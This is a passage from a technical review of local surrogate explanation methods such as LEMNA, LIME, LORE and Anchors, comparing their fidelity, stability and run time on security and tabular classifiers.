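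The second task was detecting malicious PDF files. Guo and colleagues used 4,999 malicious and 5,000 harmless files, each described by 135 features such as the number of JavaScript markers. They reduced these features to ones and zeros. The classifier was a multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network. All five classifiers had an accuracy of at least 98.6%.

LEMNA used 500 perturbations and six components for both tasks. The limit $S$ was $10^{-4}$ for the bytes, whose order matters, and $10^4$ for the PDF features. An explanation took about ten seconds. LIME also used 500 perturbations. The root-mean-square errors of the two surrogates were as follows.

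| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA | LIME's error divided by LEMNA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 | 17.5 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 | 7.8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 | 13.5 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 | 15.9 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 | 4.5 |

Guo and colleagues describe LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller on both tasks, which is roughly right for the function starts but not for the PDFs. They also tried SHAP and found it very slow and less accurate than LIME, but give no figures.

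### Three feature tests

The surrogate's error doesn't show whether the top-ranked features matter to the classifier. To check this, Guo and colleagues altered inputs in three ways and measured how many of them the classifier assigned to the explained input's class.

- The deduction test deletes the selected features from the input, so a low share is good. Deleting the top five bytes left at most 25% of inputs in their original class, and deleting the top 35 left almost none.
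- The augmentation test copies the selected features into a random input of the opposite class, so a high share is good. Copying five features was enough to flip 75% of the PDF cases.
- The synthetic test keeps the selected features and fills in the rest at random, so a high share is again good. With five features kept, 85% to 90% of the synthetic inputs got the original class.

LEMNA beat LIME and a random choice of features on all three tests. For the PDF classifier, LIME did no better than the random choice. Guo and colleagues think this is because the sparse feature vectors make the decision boundary too jagged for a linear model.

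These results are good evidence that LEMNA's top-ranked features matter to the classifiers. They are weaker evidence that the mixture or the fused lasso is why LEMNA finds those features, because Guo and colleagues report no run that omits either one. On the O0 programs, reducing $K$ from 6 to 4 changed the error from 0.0102 to 0.0105, raising $S$ tenfold changed it to 0.0114, and the feature test results barely changed. Setting $K=1$ would have shown whether the mixture helps.

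The random baseline is also easy to beat on the function-start task. Five random bytes out of 200 will rarely include the informative ones, which are usually close to the function start. At O0, 95% of functions begin with the bytes 55 89 e5. Deleting the five bytes nearest the start, without using the classifier, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the classifiers. One network had missed a function start because of the bytes 50 fd, which usually occur in the middle of a function. They copied such misclassified inputs, replaced the five most misleading features in each copy with random values, added the copies to the training data and retrained. At O2, missed starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62.

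They did not run a control that replaced five random features instead, so the extra training might account for some of the gain. The misclassified inputs also seem to come from the test set they used to measure the improvement. The size of the gain varies between runs. For the O1 classifier, the paper reports that false alarms fell from 33 to 29, but *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, the page that accompanies the published code, reports a fall from 33 to 17.

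### Why the mixture's average is a straight line

The code page describes the mixture as a piecewise linear model, which can follow a curve by using different lines in different regions. LEMNA's mixture can't follow a curve because its mixing weights are the same everywhere.

Suppose the function is $y=|x|$ and the samples lie on both sides of zero. The lines $y=x$ and $y=-x$ together pass through every sample. If both have $\sigma=0.2$, the sample at $x=0.8$ lies exactly on the first line and eight standard deviations from the second, so EM assigns it almost entirely to the first. But this assignment uses the output, 0.8. If only $x$ is known and the two weights are equal, the mixture gives 0.8 and −0.8 the same probability. Its average is therefore zero, as it is at every other $x$, so it matches $|x|$ only at $x=0$.

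For any number of components, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,(\beta_k\cdot x)=\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\beta_k\Bigr)\cdot x$$

which is a single linear model with averaged coefficients. Guo and colleagues argue that, with enough samples, a finite set of linear models can approximate a non-linear boundary almost perfectly. That requires a rule for which model applies to which input. A related technique called a mixture of experts has such a rule, because its weights depend on $x$. In LEMNA, only the classifier's own output can separate the components.

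### What an error at the input shows

Guo and colleagues give no formula for choosing the component. Their illustration shows several lines that together follow a bent boundary, with the best one passing through the input. But many linear models can pass through the input, and they can give very different explanations.

The sickness score is an example of this. It is 2 for a patient with both symptoms and 5 for a patient with only one. LEMNA's published equations have no intercept, so a component's prediction for a patient with both symptoms is the sum of its two coefficients.

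| Coefficients for fever and cough | Both symptoms | Fever only | Cough only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and −3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| −3 and 5 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| *The model's score* | *2* | *5* | *5* |

All three components have zero error for this patient, but the cough raises the score in some and lowers it in others. A component can even have zero error without ranking the features, by giving every feature the same coefficient, equal to the classifier's output divided by the sum of the feature values.

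The errors that Guo and colleagues report are of this kind. For each test input, they fitted a mixture and compared one predicted probability with the classifier's output for that input. They don't specify whether the prediction was the mixture's average or the value of one component. If it was the average, the surrogate was linear, so non-linearity can't explain its advantage over LIME. If it was the component closest to the classifier's output, they needed to know that output to choose the prediction.

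Picking the closest of several predictions lowers the error even if none of them is accurate. If six predictions had independent errors, normally distributed around zero and as large as LIME's, choosing the closest one each time would cut the root-mean-square error to about a quarter. LIME's error on the PDFs would fall from 0.1178 to 0.029, close to LEMNA's 0.0264. On the O0 programs it would fall from 0.1784 to 0.044, so this effect alone would not explain LEMNA's 0.0102.

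A fairer test would be to measure the error on new perturbations around the input, as Shrestha and colleagues did for HF-LIME, and to choose the mixture component without using the classifier's outputs on those perturbations.

Sorting samples by their output can also remove the effect that needs explaining. Suppose a PDF classifier outputs 1 if the JavaScript feature is present and 0 if it is deleted. A single linear model with a coefficient of 1 for JavaScript describes this perfectly. But if the mixture's components had intercepts, two constant components, one at 1 and one at 0, would fit the samples just as well, and neither would give JavaScript any weight.

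### What the fused lasso groups

The fused lasso models neither interaction nor statistical dependence between features, although Guo and colleagues say it captures "feature dependency", a phrase that covers both. When it gives two neighbouring features the same coefficient, they contribute $\beta(x_2+x_3)$ to the surrogate. The effect of $x_2$ still doesn't depend on whether $x_3$ is present, so the surrogate contains no interaction.

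The analyst chooses $S$ by hand, and the constraint applies to adjacent features whether or not they are correlated, so it doesn't estimate statistical dependence either. In a hospital table, it would pull together the coefficients of two unrelated adjacent columns, but would barely link body weight and body-mass index if they were at opposite ends.

When neighbouring features belong together, as they often do in text and code, the constraint can reduce noise in the coefficients. But it distorts the coefficients when neighbours have opposite effects. If one word adds 1 to the output and the next subtracts 1, forcing their coefficients to be equal makes both zero under balanced random deletion.

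Guo and colleagues set $S=10^{-4}$ for the byte sequences, which is extremely strict if taken literally. The largest and smallest of a component's 200 coefficients can then differ by at most 0.0001. A byte's value is at most 255, so for two bytes of equal value, the surrogate's predicted effects of deleting them can differ by at most 0.026. Yet deleting LEMNA's top five bytes changed the class of at least three-quarters of the inputs. The ranking may still be useful, but coefficients this close together can't describe how much more one byte matters than another. The published code uses the R package genlasso for the fused lasso and may apply $S$ differently from the equation.

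For the PDFs, the constraint does nothing. The classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the differences between neighbouring coefficients should not add up to anywhere near 10,000. Guo and colleagues chose this setting because they considered the PDF features relatively independent, but some of them clearly aren't. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) re-implemented the same classifier and found that 88% of malicious files had a non-zero value for one JavaScript count and 83.4% for another. At least 71% of malicious files must therefore have non-zero values for both, while at most 5.2% of harmless files do.

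LEMNA still deletes features at random, so it can produce files with one of these counts and not the other. Its constraint on the surrogate's coefficients can't change which inputs the classifier has to evaluate. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attack on LIME and SHAP would therefore also work on LEMNA. The attack recognises the perturbed inputs, because they look so unlike real data, and passes them to a different model that gives innocent-looking answers.

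Deletion can also leave machine code unchanged, because zero is an ordinary byte there. One of the padding instructions LEMNA highlighted before a function start is 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00. If deleting a byte means setting it to zero, deleting any of the last four changes nothing, so the samples contain no information about them. Any coefficient they receive comes from their neighbours through the fused lasso.

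### A Bayesian mixture with a different penalty

Two of LEMNA's authors also worked on a related method, which Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, designed mainly for images. It doesn't fix the number of components in advance. The analyst sets an upper limit $J$, and a prior called a truncated Dirichlet process favours using fewer components. Each weight takes a random fraction $u_j$ of what the earlier ones have left over:

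$$\pi_j=u_j\prod_{l<j}(1-u_l)$$

The method replaces the fused lasso with the elastic net, which penalises both the absolute size and the square of each coefficient. This penalty tends to keep or drop correlated features together, wherever they are in the input. Its strength can differ between components. The method estimates the parameters by drawing samples of them with Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of using EM.

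The elastic net responds to correlations in the data, so it comes closer than the fused lasso to handling statistical dependence, but only if the data contain those correlations. For photographs, Guo, Huang and colleagues generated the samples as LIME does, by deleting image segments independently. The ones and zeros that record which segments were kept are then uncorrelated, apart from chance, so the penalty has no correlated features to group.

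They tested the method by keeping only the top-ranked segments of an image, blanking the rest and checking whether the classifier still recognised it. They kept 20 segments for the digits and clothes and 10 for the photographs.

| Images | Bayesian mixture | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 99.95% | 94.10% |
| Clothes | 100% | 98.32% | 90.10% |
| Photographs | 85.6% | 66.05% | 14.20% |

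The mixture has a large advantage over LIME only on the photographs, where the classifier's probability for the correct class averaged 69% for the mixture and 47% for LIME. These probabilities varied a lot, though, with reported intervals of 48% to 90% for the mixture and 31% to 69% for LIME. An explanation took from 37.5 seconds for a digit to 139 seconds for a photograph.

Guo, Huang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their approach. It assumes that a single component is enough to describe the model near one input, which is sometimes false. In such cases they suggest combining the coefficients of several components. It also treats features as independent and may not perform well on recurrent networks, the kind of model that LEMNA's fused lasso was meant for.

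The published code mixes the two methods. Its PDF example fits a Dirichlet-process mixture to a group of files at once, but the LEMNA paper describes fitting six components around each file, so running the example doesn't reproduce LEMNA's published result on PDFs.

### An independent comparison

Warnecke and colleagues compared LEMNA with LIME, SHAP and three methods that need access to a network's internals. They re-implemented four security classifiers:

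- Mimicus+, a version of Guo and colleagues' PDF classifier
- Drebin+, which detects Android malware from features such as an app's permissions
- DAMD, which detects Android malware from raw instructions
- VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code

The main measure was a deletion test, scored by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Integrated gradients (last column) was the best method overall and is one of the methods that need access to the model's internals.

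| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 | 0.446 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 | 0.206 |
| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.499 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 | 0.574 |

LIME beat LEMNA on all four. The DAMD result doesn't reveal much about either method, because 500 perturbations can't separate the effects of up to half a million instructions, and none of the three perturbation methods had much impact on that classifier. The PDF result is the most informative. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LIME did no better than picking PDF features at random, but here it came close to integrated gradients on the same kind of data.

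The two studies differ in several ways. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three components, where Guo and colleagues used six. The number of components probably doesn't explain why LEMNA lost, since Guo and colleagues' results hardly changed between four and six. The fused lasso can't explain the loss on the PDFs either, because both studies effectively switched it off there.

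LEMNA may have had too little data. LIME fits one linear model to all 500 samples, whereas LEMNA divides them among its components, which leaves about 167 samples each for three components and about 83 each for six. On the PDFs, each component has up to 135 coefficients to estimate, though the task is easier when some features are already zero, because those can't be deleted.

The versions of LIME also differ. Warnecke and colleagues measured the closeness of a perturbation to the input by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For a file described by ones and zeros, a copy that keeps half of the ones has a similarity of 0.71, so distant samples still have considerable influence if the similarity is used directly as the weight. Guo and colleagues report only one LIME setting, the number of samples. If their neighbourhood width was too small, the weights could have been close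 to zero, which Tan and colleagues found to be a problem for LIME on images. That would explain why LIME did as badly as a random choice, but it can't be confirmed from the published settings.

Warnecke and colleagues didn't repeat the task of finding the bytes that mark function starts, so neither study settles how well LEMNA does it. Their closest match to it is VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that reads code, and LEMNA trailed LIME by more on VulDeePecker than on any other classifier.

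### Density, instability and run time

Warnecke and colleagues also measured sparsity, meaning how many features get a relevance close to zero. An analyst can only inspect a few features at a time, so sparser explanations are easier to use. By this measure, LEMNA's explanations were less sparse than LIME's on every classifier.

| Classifier | Limit $S$ in LEMNA | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | $10^4$ | 0.757 | 0.681 |
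| Mimicus+ | $10^4$ | 0.752 | 0.727 |
| DAMD | $10^{-3}$ | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| VulDeePecker | $10^{-3}$ | 0.745 | 0.416 |

The gap is much larger for the two classifiers where the fused lasso was active. On VulDeePecker, LEMNA gave many tokens a relevance close to the maximum, which Warnecke and colleagues attribute to the fused lasso. One would expect this from the constraint, because nearly equal coefficients all end up close to 1 when divided by the largest. For one malicious Android app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as relevant, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, marked 14.

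LEMNA's explanations also changed from run to run. Over three runs on the same PDF, the lists of the top ten features overlapped by 30% on average, compared with 45% for LIME. Two random lists of ten out of 135 features would overlap by about 7%. On VulDeePecker the overlap was 42% for LEMNA and 45% for LIME, but with only 50 tokens, two random lists would overlap by 20%. Random deletion causes some of this instability in both methods. In LEMNA, EM may add to it, because EM starts from a guess and can settle on different components depending on that guess.

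LEMNA took 2.6 seconds per PDF to fit the surrogate, while LIME took 0.03 seconds. On DAMD, LEMNA took about 11 minutes on average and about an hour for the largest app, while LIME took less than a second on average. These times don't include creating and classifying the perturbations, which both methods have to do.

Both methods fail on inputs whose predicted class almost never changes when features are randomly deleted, because the regression has little variation to fit. Warnecke and colleagues found that for 14% of the PDFs and 66% of the Drebin+ apps, fewer than 5% of the perturbations changed the class. Most of these inputs were harmless, because deleting features rarely makes a file or app look malicious.

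They recommend integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation if the network's internals are available, and LIME if they aren't. They also tested training a copy of the network on its predictions and explaining the copy instead. The copy's top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% on Drebin+ and about 55% on Mimicus+.

### Later security research

After this comparison, the 2021 survey *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models* still repeated Guo and colleagues' original claims that LEMNA can approximate a local decision boundary correctly and gives high-fidelity results by preserving both non-linearity and feature dependency. The mixture's linear average and the random deletions both count against those claims.

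In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) warn instead that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP in security applications. They cite Warnecke and colleagues for this, but in the deletion test LEMNA did worse than SHAP on DAMD and better on the other three classifiers. Their own experiments, on log anomalies, malware and manipulated images, didn't include LEMNA. In those experiments, methods based on backpropagation identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP did.

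A different survey, also called *SoK* for short (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), reviewed over 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security. It classed LEMNA as a non-linear variant of LIME, although the average of LEMNA's mixture of linear models is itself linear.

Some newer work on intrusion detection still uses LIME rather than LEMNA. *L-XAIDS* (2025) mentions that an earlier study used LEMNA on an anomaly detector, but explains its own classifier with LIME, combined with the tool ELI5 for global explanations. It cites LIME's suitability for tabular data and rejects SHAP as too slow for data with many features.

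## Surrogates made of curves, trees and rules

LEMNA's mixture of linear models averages out to a single line, so it can't follow a bend in the output of the model being explained. Surrogates made of curves, trees or rules can, but trees and rules give conditions such as "income at most 900" instead of coefficients, and some curved surrogates give nothing that a person can read directly.

### Quadratic terms

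The smallest change to LIME is to add squares and products to the linear model. If $u_i$ is the difference between feature $i$ and its value in the input, a full quadratic surrogate is

$$g(u)=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i u_i+\sum_i\gamma_i u_i^2+\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}u_iu_j$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the slope at the input, $\gamma_i$ measures curvature and $\delta_{ij}$ measures the interaction between two features. QLIME, which Bramhall and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces LIME's line with a quadratic model. Shrestha and colleagues expect this to raise fidelity but warn that it may make the explanation harder to interpret.

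The quadratic surrogate recovers the squared temperature risk model exactly, with $\gamma=1$, whereas a line gives a coefficient of zero at 37 °C.

A quadratic surrogate does less well on the interval classifier, which outputs 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. At $x=0$, with Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation 1, the best quadratic is about $0.92-0.24x^2$. It correctly falls in both directions, but it keeps falling, and at $x=3$ it predicts −1.25 when the classifier outputs 0.

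Squares add nothing when the perturbations are masks, so for text and images only the products can improve the fit.

The products also give a quadratic surrogate many more coefficients to estimate. With 13 features, a linear model has 14 coefficients and a full quadratic has 105. With 32 features, the numbers are 33 and 561, so the 500 perturbations Guo and colleagues used for LEMNA could not determine the quadratic without a further constraint.

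### Hinge functions and splines

A spline bends only where the data call for it. Its building blocks are pairs of hinge functions:

$$(x-t)_+=\max(x-t,\,0)\qquad (t-x)_+=\max(t-x,\,0)$$

The point $t$ is called a knot. Only the first hinge is nonzero to the right of the knot, and only the second to the left. The surrogate $\beta_0+\beta_1(x-t)_++\beta_2(t-x)_+$ therefore has slope $\beta_1$ on the right and $-\beta_2$ on the left. It is a V if the two coefficients are equal, and a straight line if they are equal in size but opposite in sign.

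If risk equals the squared distance from 37 °C and the perturbations have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the best piecewise-linear fit with a knot at 37 °C rises by 2.2 per degree on each side. It accounts for 88% of the variation in risk, while a straight line accounts for none. A doctor could read it as "risk rises if the temperature moves either way from 37".

Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), published by Jerome Friedman in 1991, finds the knots automatically. It considers every observed value of every feature as a possible knot and builds the model step by step. It can also multiply hinges of different features to represent interactions. The analyst limits the number of terms and how many features a product may combine.

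HF-LIME combines MARS with LEMON's sampling. Across 90 combinations of dataset, classifier and neighbourhood width, Shrestha and colleagues found that its error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. The comparison with LEMON better shows the effect of the surrogate, because LEMON fits a line but samples in the same way, whereas LIME also samples differently.

HF-LIME had a lower error than LEMON in 83 of the 90 combinations and tied in five.

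| Dataset | Random forest: LEMON | Random forest: HF-LIME | Neural network: LEMON | Neural network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

At this width, the spline cuts the error by an average of 38% for the forests but by less than 4% for the neural networks. This is probably because a forest splits on one feature at a time, as a hinge does, whereas a neural network can bend along a diagonal that involves many features.

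On the breast cancer data, the spline did worse than the line for the neural network. A spline with enough terms can reproduce any line, so this one must have either overfitted its training samples or had too few terms. The paper doesn't give the number of training samples or the limits on the terms, so it's hard to tell which.

A low error for the spline also doesn't guarantee good attributions. HF-LIME takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and aggregates the contributions that involve the same feature. If aggregating means adding, a straight line with slope 1 gets $1+(-1)=0$, while a V with slopes $-1$ and $1$, which is flat on average, gets $1+1=2$. HF-LIME also counts a hinge's coefficient when the hinge is zero at the input. It would be safer to show the reader the knot and the two slopes.

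Shrestha and colleagues say HF-LIME relaxes the assumptions of both linearity and feature independence. Its products of hinges can capture interactions in the model, but its sampler chooses directions around the input uniformly. The sampler is therefore as likely to raise a patient's weight while lowering their body-mass index as it is to raise both. The claim about independence is based only on the surrogate, and the method does not account for statistical dependence in the data.

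BMB-LIME, which Hung and Lee published in 2024, also uses MARS. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it fits weighted splines to many random resamples of the perturbations, averages the splines, and adds a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty. Averaging should make the fit less dependent on any one sample, but the average can have far more knots than any single spline, which makes it harder to interpret.

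### Support vector regression with grouped features

Shi, Du and Fan (2020), in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, changed both the surrogate and the perturbations. Their method, LEDSNA, fits a support vector regression, which predicts the output for a perturbation $z$ from its similarity to the training perturbations $z_i$:

$$g(z)=\sum_i w_i\,k(z,z_i)$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 when two perturbations are similar and close to 0 when they are very different. Errors smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ add nothing to the training loss, and a penalty on the weights $w_i$ discourages overfitting. With a Gaussian $k$, the surrogate can fit almost any smooth curve.

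LEDSNA accounts for links between features by keeping or deleting related words together, using a language-analysis tool to find them. For images, it selects sets of superpixels that all touch one another. At most four regions of a flat image can all share borders, so this rule, taken literally, keeps no more than four superpixels and blanks out the rest, which produces images very unlike a photograph. Grouping features also doesn't make the replacement values any more realistic.

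Shi and colleagues compared LEDSNA with LIME on a sentiment classifier and 1,000 Chinese reviews. LEDSNA had a smaller error at the input for 95% of the reviews and a higher R² for 98.4%. They also published results for six photographs, where R² ranged from 0.32 to 0.63 for LIME and from 0.59 to 0.98 for LEDSNA. The classifier recognised a butterfly in one picture with a probability of 0.90. LEDSNA's surrogate also predicted 0.90, while LIME's predicted 1.60, which is impossible for a probability.

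As with LEMNA, a small error at the input is weak evidence that the surrogate fits well around it. For a photograph of a church, LEDSNA matched the classifier's probability to within 0.0005 but accounted for only 59% of the variation across perturbations. The R² results are more useful, although they can't separate the effect of the curve from that of the grouping.

Shi and colleagues also don't explain how LEDSNA derives its coefficient for each feature from a Gaussian kernel surrogate. Each weight $w_i$ in that surrogate belongs to a perturbation, not to a feature. Without the derivation, readers can't tell whether the highlighted words are as faithful to the model as the surrogate is.

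### LORE: a tree and the changes that would flip the decision

A decision tree splits the inputs by one condition after another and gives every input in the same final group, or leaf, the same prediction. This suits interactions, because a condition further down applies only to inputs that met the conditions above it. On the sickness score, a tree that splits on fever and then on cough makes no error, but it has one leaf for each of the four possible masks, with the values 0, 5, 5 and 2. With only one split, the tree's mean squared error is 4.25, slightly worse than the linear fit's 4.

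In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) used a tree as the surrogate in their method, LORE. To get perturbations on both sides of the nearest decision boundary, they generated them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidates and keeps the best.

1. *Start.* LORE makes 500 copies of the input.
2. *Score.* It scores each copy $z$ of the input $x$ by

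$$I[f(z)=f(x)]+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-I[z=x]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. A high score goes to a copy that is close to the input and in the same class, but not identical to it.

3. *Breed.* It keeps the best copies, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and replaces other values at random. It repeats this for ten generations.
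4. *Cross the boundary.* It runs the same search again from 500 new copies, this time rewarding those in the *other* class.
5. *Fit.* It trains a decision tree on all 1,000 perturbations.
6. *Read.* The conditions on the input's path through the tree become the explanation. LORE then looks for paths to the other class that break the fewest of their conditions, and reports these as counterfactual rules.

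In one LORE example, a bank denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The tree's rule denies loans to clerks aged 25 or under who earn at most 900. Four paths lead to a loan. Two require an age over 25 and one other change, so LORE drops them and keeps the two that require a single change, either an income above 900 or a job in the category "other". These paths show the applicant what would change the decision, which LIME's coefficients indicate only indirectly.

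Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets about income, reoffending and credit, with a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network for each. LORE's tree agreed with the model on 96% of the inputs explained. Agreement was higher on the 1,000 perturbations, with an F1 score of 0.993, but the tree had been trained on them.

The counterfactual rules are much less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues made the smallest change that a rule required, the model's prediction matched the tree's only 59% of the time. For example, if the clerk raised their income to just over 900, the tree would grant the loan, but the bank's model might well still deny it. A tree's thresholds fall somewhere between the training samples, and the smallest change puts the input right beside a threshold, where a small error in the threshold's position matters most.

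The genetic search seems to help with these rules. A simpler method, which used nearby records and random perturbations balanced between the two classes, agreed with the model on 49% of the counterfactuals. On the inputs themselves, it did as well as LORE, at 97%.

LORE's tree agreed with the model's decision on the explained input more often than LIME's linear model in six of nine comparisons. The advantage was clearest for the forests, where LORE scored between 0.90 and 0.94 and LIME between 0.82 and 0.88. For the neural networks, LIME agreed more often on two of the three datasets. However, a surrogate can easily match a single yes-or-no decision, and can do so for the wrong reasons.

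LORE does not assume a linear boundary, but it still assumes independent features. When it replaces a value at random, it draws the new one from that feature's own distribution, regardless of the other features' values. Learned sampling distributions address this problem.

### LIMEtree and neural decision trees

LIME explains one class at a time. For an image that might show a dog, a wolf or a fox, it fits three separate surrogates, which can give competing evidence. To keep the explanations of different classes consistent, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's *LIMEtree* (2020; journal version *LIMETREE*, 2025) fits a single regression tree to the probabilities of several classes. Each leaf holds one probability per class, so all the explanations refer to the same groups of inputs, and a reader can see how deleting a patch moves the prediction from one class to another.

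*LIMEtree* argues that trees assume neither linearity nor feature independence. This is true of the tree itself but not of the perturbations. A tree can also match the model on every mask, but this may take $2^M$ leaves for $M$ features. For the nine-word sentence about skipping work, that could mean 512 leaves, one for every possible shortened version, and the tree would then just list the model's outputs.

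Trees are also bad at describing a steady slope, because they have to approximate it with steps. Suppose the model adds up ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree that cuts every feature's range in half has 1,024 leaves and accounts for 75% of the variation in the model's output. A linear surrogate reproduces the model exactly with eleven coefficients.

Neural decision trees are meant to fix this by softening the splits. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) fits an ordinary tree to the perturbations and converts it into an equivalent neural network, with one neuron per split and one per leaf. It then replaces each hard threshold with $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the sharpness, and trains the network further to match the model.

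They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on each of eight datasets. They measured fidelity by R² and stability by the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same input from different random perturbations. A stability of 1 means that the explanations all point in the same direction.

| Dataset | R²: line | R²: plain tree | R²: neural tree | Stability: line | Stability: neural tree |
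|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
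| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest R² on seven datasets, but the linear surrogate was clearly better on Ames housing. The linear surrogate also beat the plain tree on the diabetes data, so the networks trained on these two datasets were probably close to linear near the inputs being explained. No surrogate is best for every model, and the linear one is worth trying first because fitting it takes little compute.

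The neural tree was less stable than the linear surrogate on all eight datasets. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only someone who ran the method many times and had a way to pick the best result. Their definition of fidelity doesn't require testing on new perturbations, so overfitting may account for some of the gain in R².

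The soft splits weaken the tree's main advantage, a path of conditions that a person can follow. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set $\gamma=1$ and describe trees whose features lie between 0 and 1. Before further training, an input 0.1 above a threshold therefore gets 0.10 from that split, where a hard split would give 1. The input belongs partly to both branches, and so partly to many leaves. Their proof that explanations change smoothly from one input to the next uses the surrogate's gradient as the explanation, which is again one slope per feature.

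### Anchors: a rule for one region

Ribeiro and colleagues followed LIME with Anchors in 2018. It gives the reader a single rule, called an anchor, such as "if the patient has a fever, the model predicts illness". The rule doesn't come from a surrogate that covers the whole neighbourhood. Two numbers describe it:

$$\text{precision}(A)=\Pr[f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A]$$

$$\text{coverage}(A)=\Pr[z\text{ satisfies }A]$$

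A rule's precision is the share of perturbations meeting its conditions that get the same prediction as the input. Its coverage is the share of inputs that meet those conditions. Guidotti and colleagues measured coverage on the real records to be explained. A rule that listed every value in a patient's record would have perfect precision but cover almost nobody else. Anchors therefore searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a minimum precision, for example 95%.

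The method builds the rule one condition at a time. At each step it could add many different conditions, and it can estimate the precision of each candidate rule only by generating perturbations that satisfy the rule and querying the model on them. With 100 perturbations, the standard error for a rule whose precision is 95% is about two percentage points. With 1,000 it is 0.7 points, but testing 50 candidates that thoroughly would take 50,000 model calls.

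Anchors reduces the number of model calls by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine and each model call is a play. The algorithm uses few calls on candidates that are clearly bad and more on those that are hard to tell apart.

A rule describes only the region where its conditions hold. For the interval classifier at $x=0.1$, the rule "if $x$ is between 0 and 1, the output is 1" has a precision of 100%. It doesn't cover −0.5, where the output is also 1, or inputs just above 1, where the output drops to 0. A linear surrogate makes a prediction for every input, including those where it is badly wrong. The rule avoids those errors because it doesn't describe the rest of the boundary, so a user who wants to know how to change the decision needs other information.

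The precision also depends on how the perturbations are sampled. Suppose a classifier flags patients whose sickness score is 5, and the patient being explained has a fever but no cough. The rule "fever means flagged" is right whenever a perturbed patient has no cough. If 5% of all patients have a cough and the sampler draws coughs independently of fever, the rule has a precision of 95% and passes. But if 60% of patients with a fever also have a cough, the rule is right for only 40% of the real patients it covers.

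According to Guidotti and colleagues, Anchors generates perturbations the same way LIME does, so this can happen in practice. A user who reads "95% precise" as a statement about real patients would be mistaken.

Guidotti and colleagues also compared Anchors with LORE. The two had similar precision, but LORE's rules had higher coverage and were more consistent over ten runs on the same input. For a support vector machine on the credit data, the sets of features overlapped by 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors on a scale from 0 to 1, though on the reoffending data the scores were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.70. LORE's developers ran these tests and measured precision on generated neighbours, so the results don't show how well either method's rules would work on real records.

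Two precise rules for the same decision can look different. For one person in the credit data, Anchors gave the conditions as a critical credit history and a loan of up to 18 months. LORE gave the same credit history, a loan of more than 836, home ownership and no other debtors. Both rules can be correct, because more than one set of conditions may be enough for the prediction. A rule also doesn't show which condition matters most, which coefficients are at least meant to show.

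### Fidelity and readability

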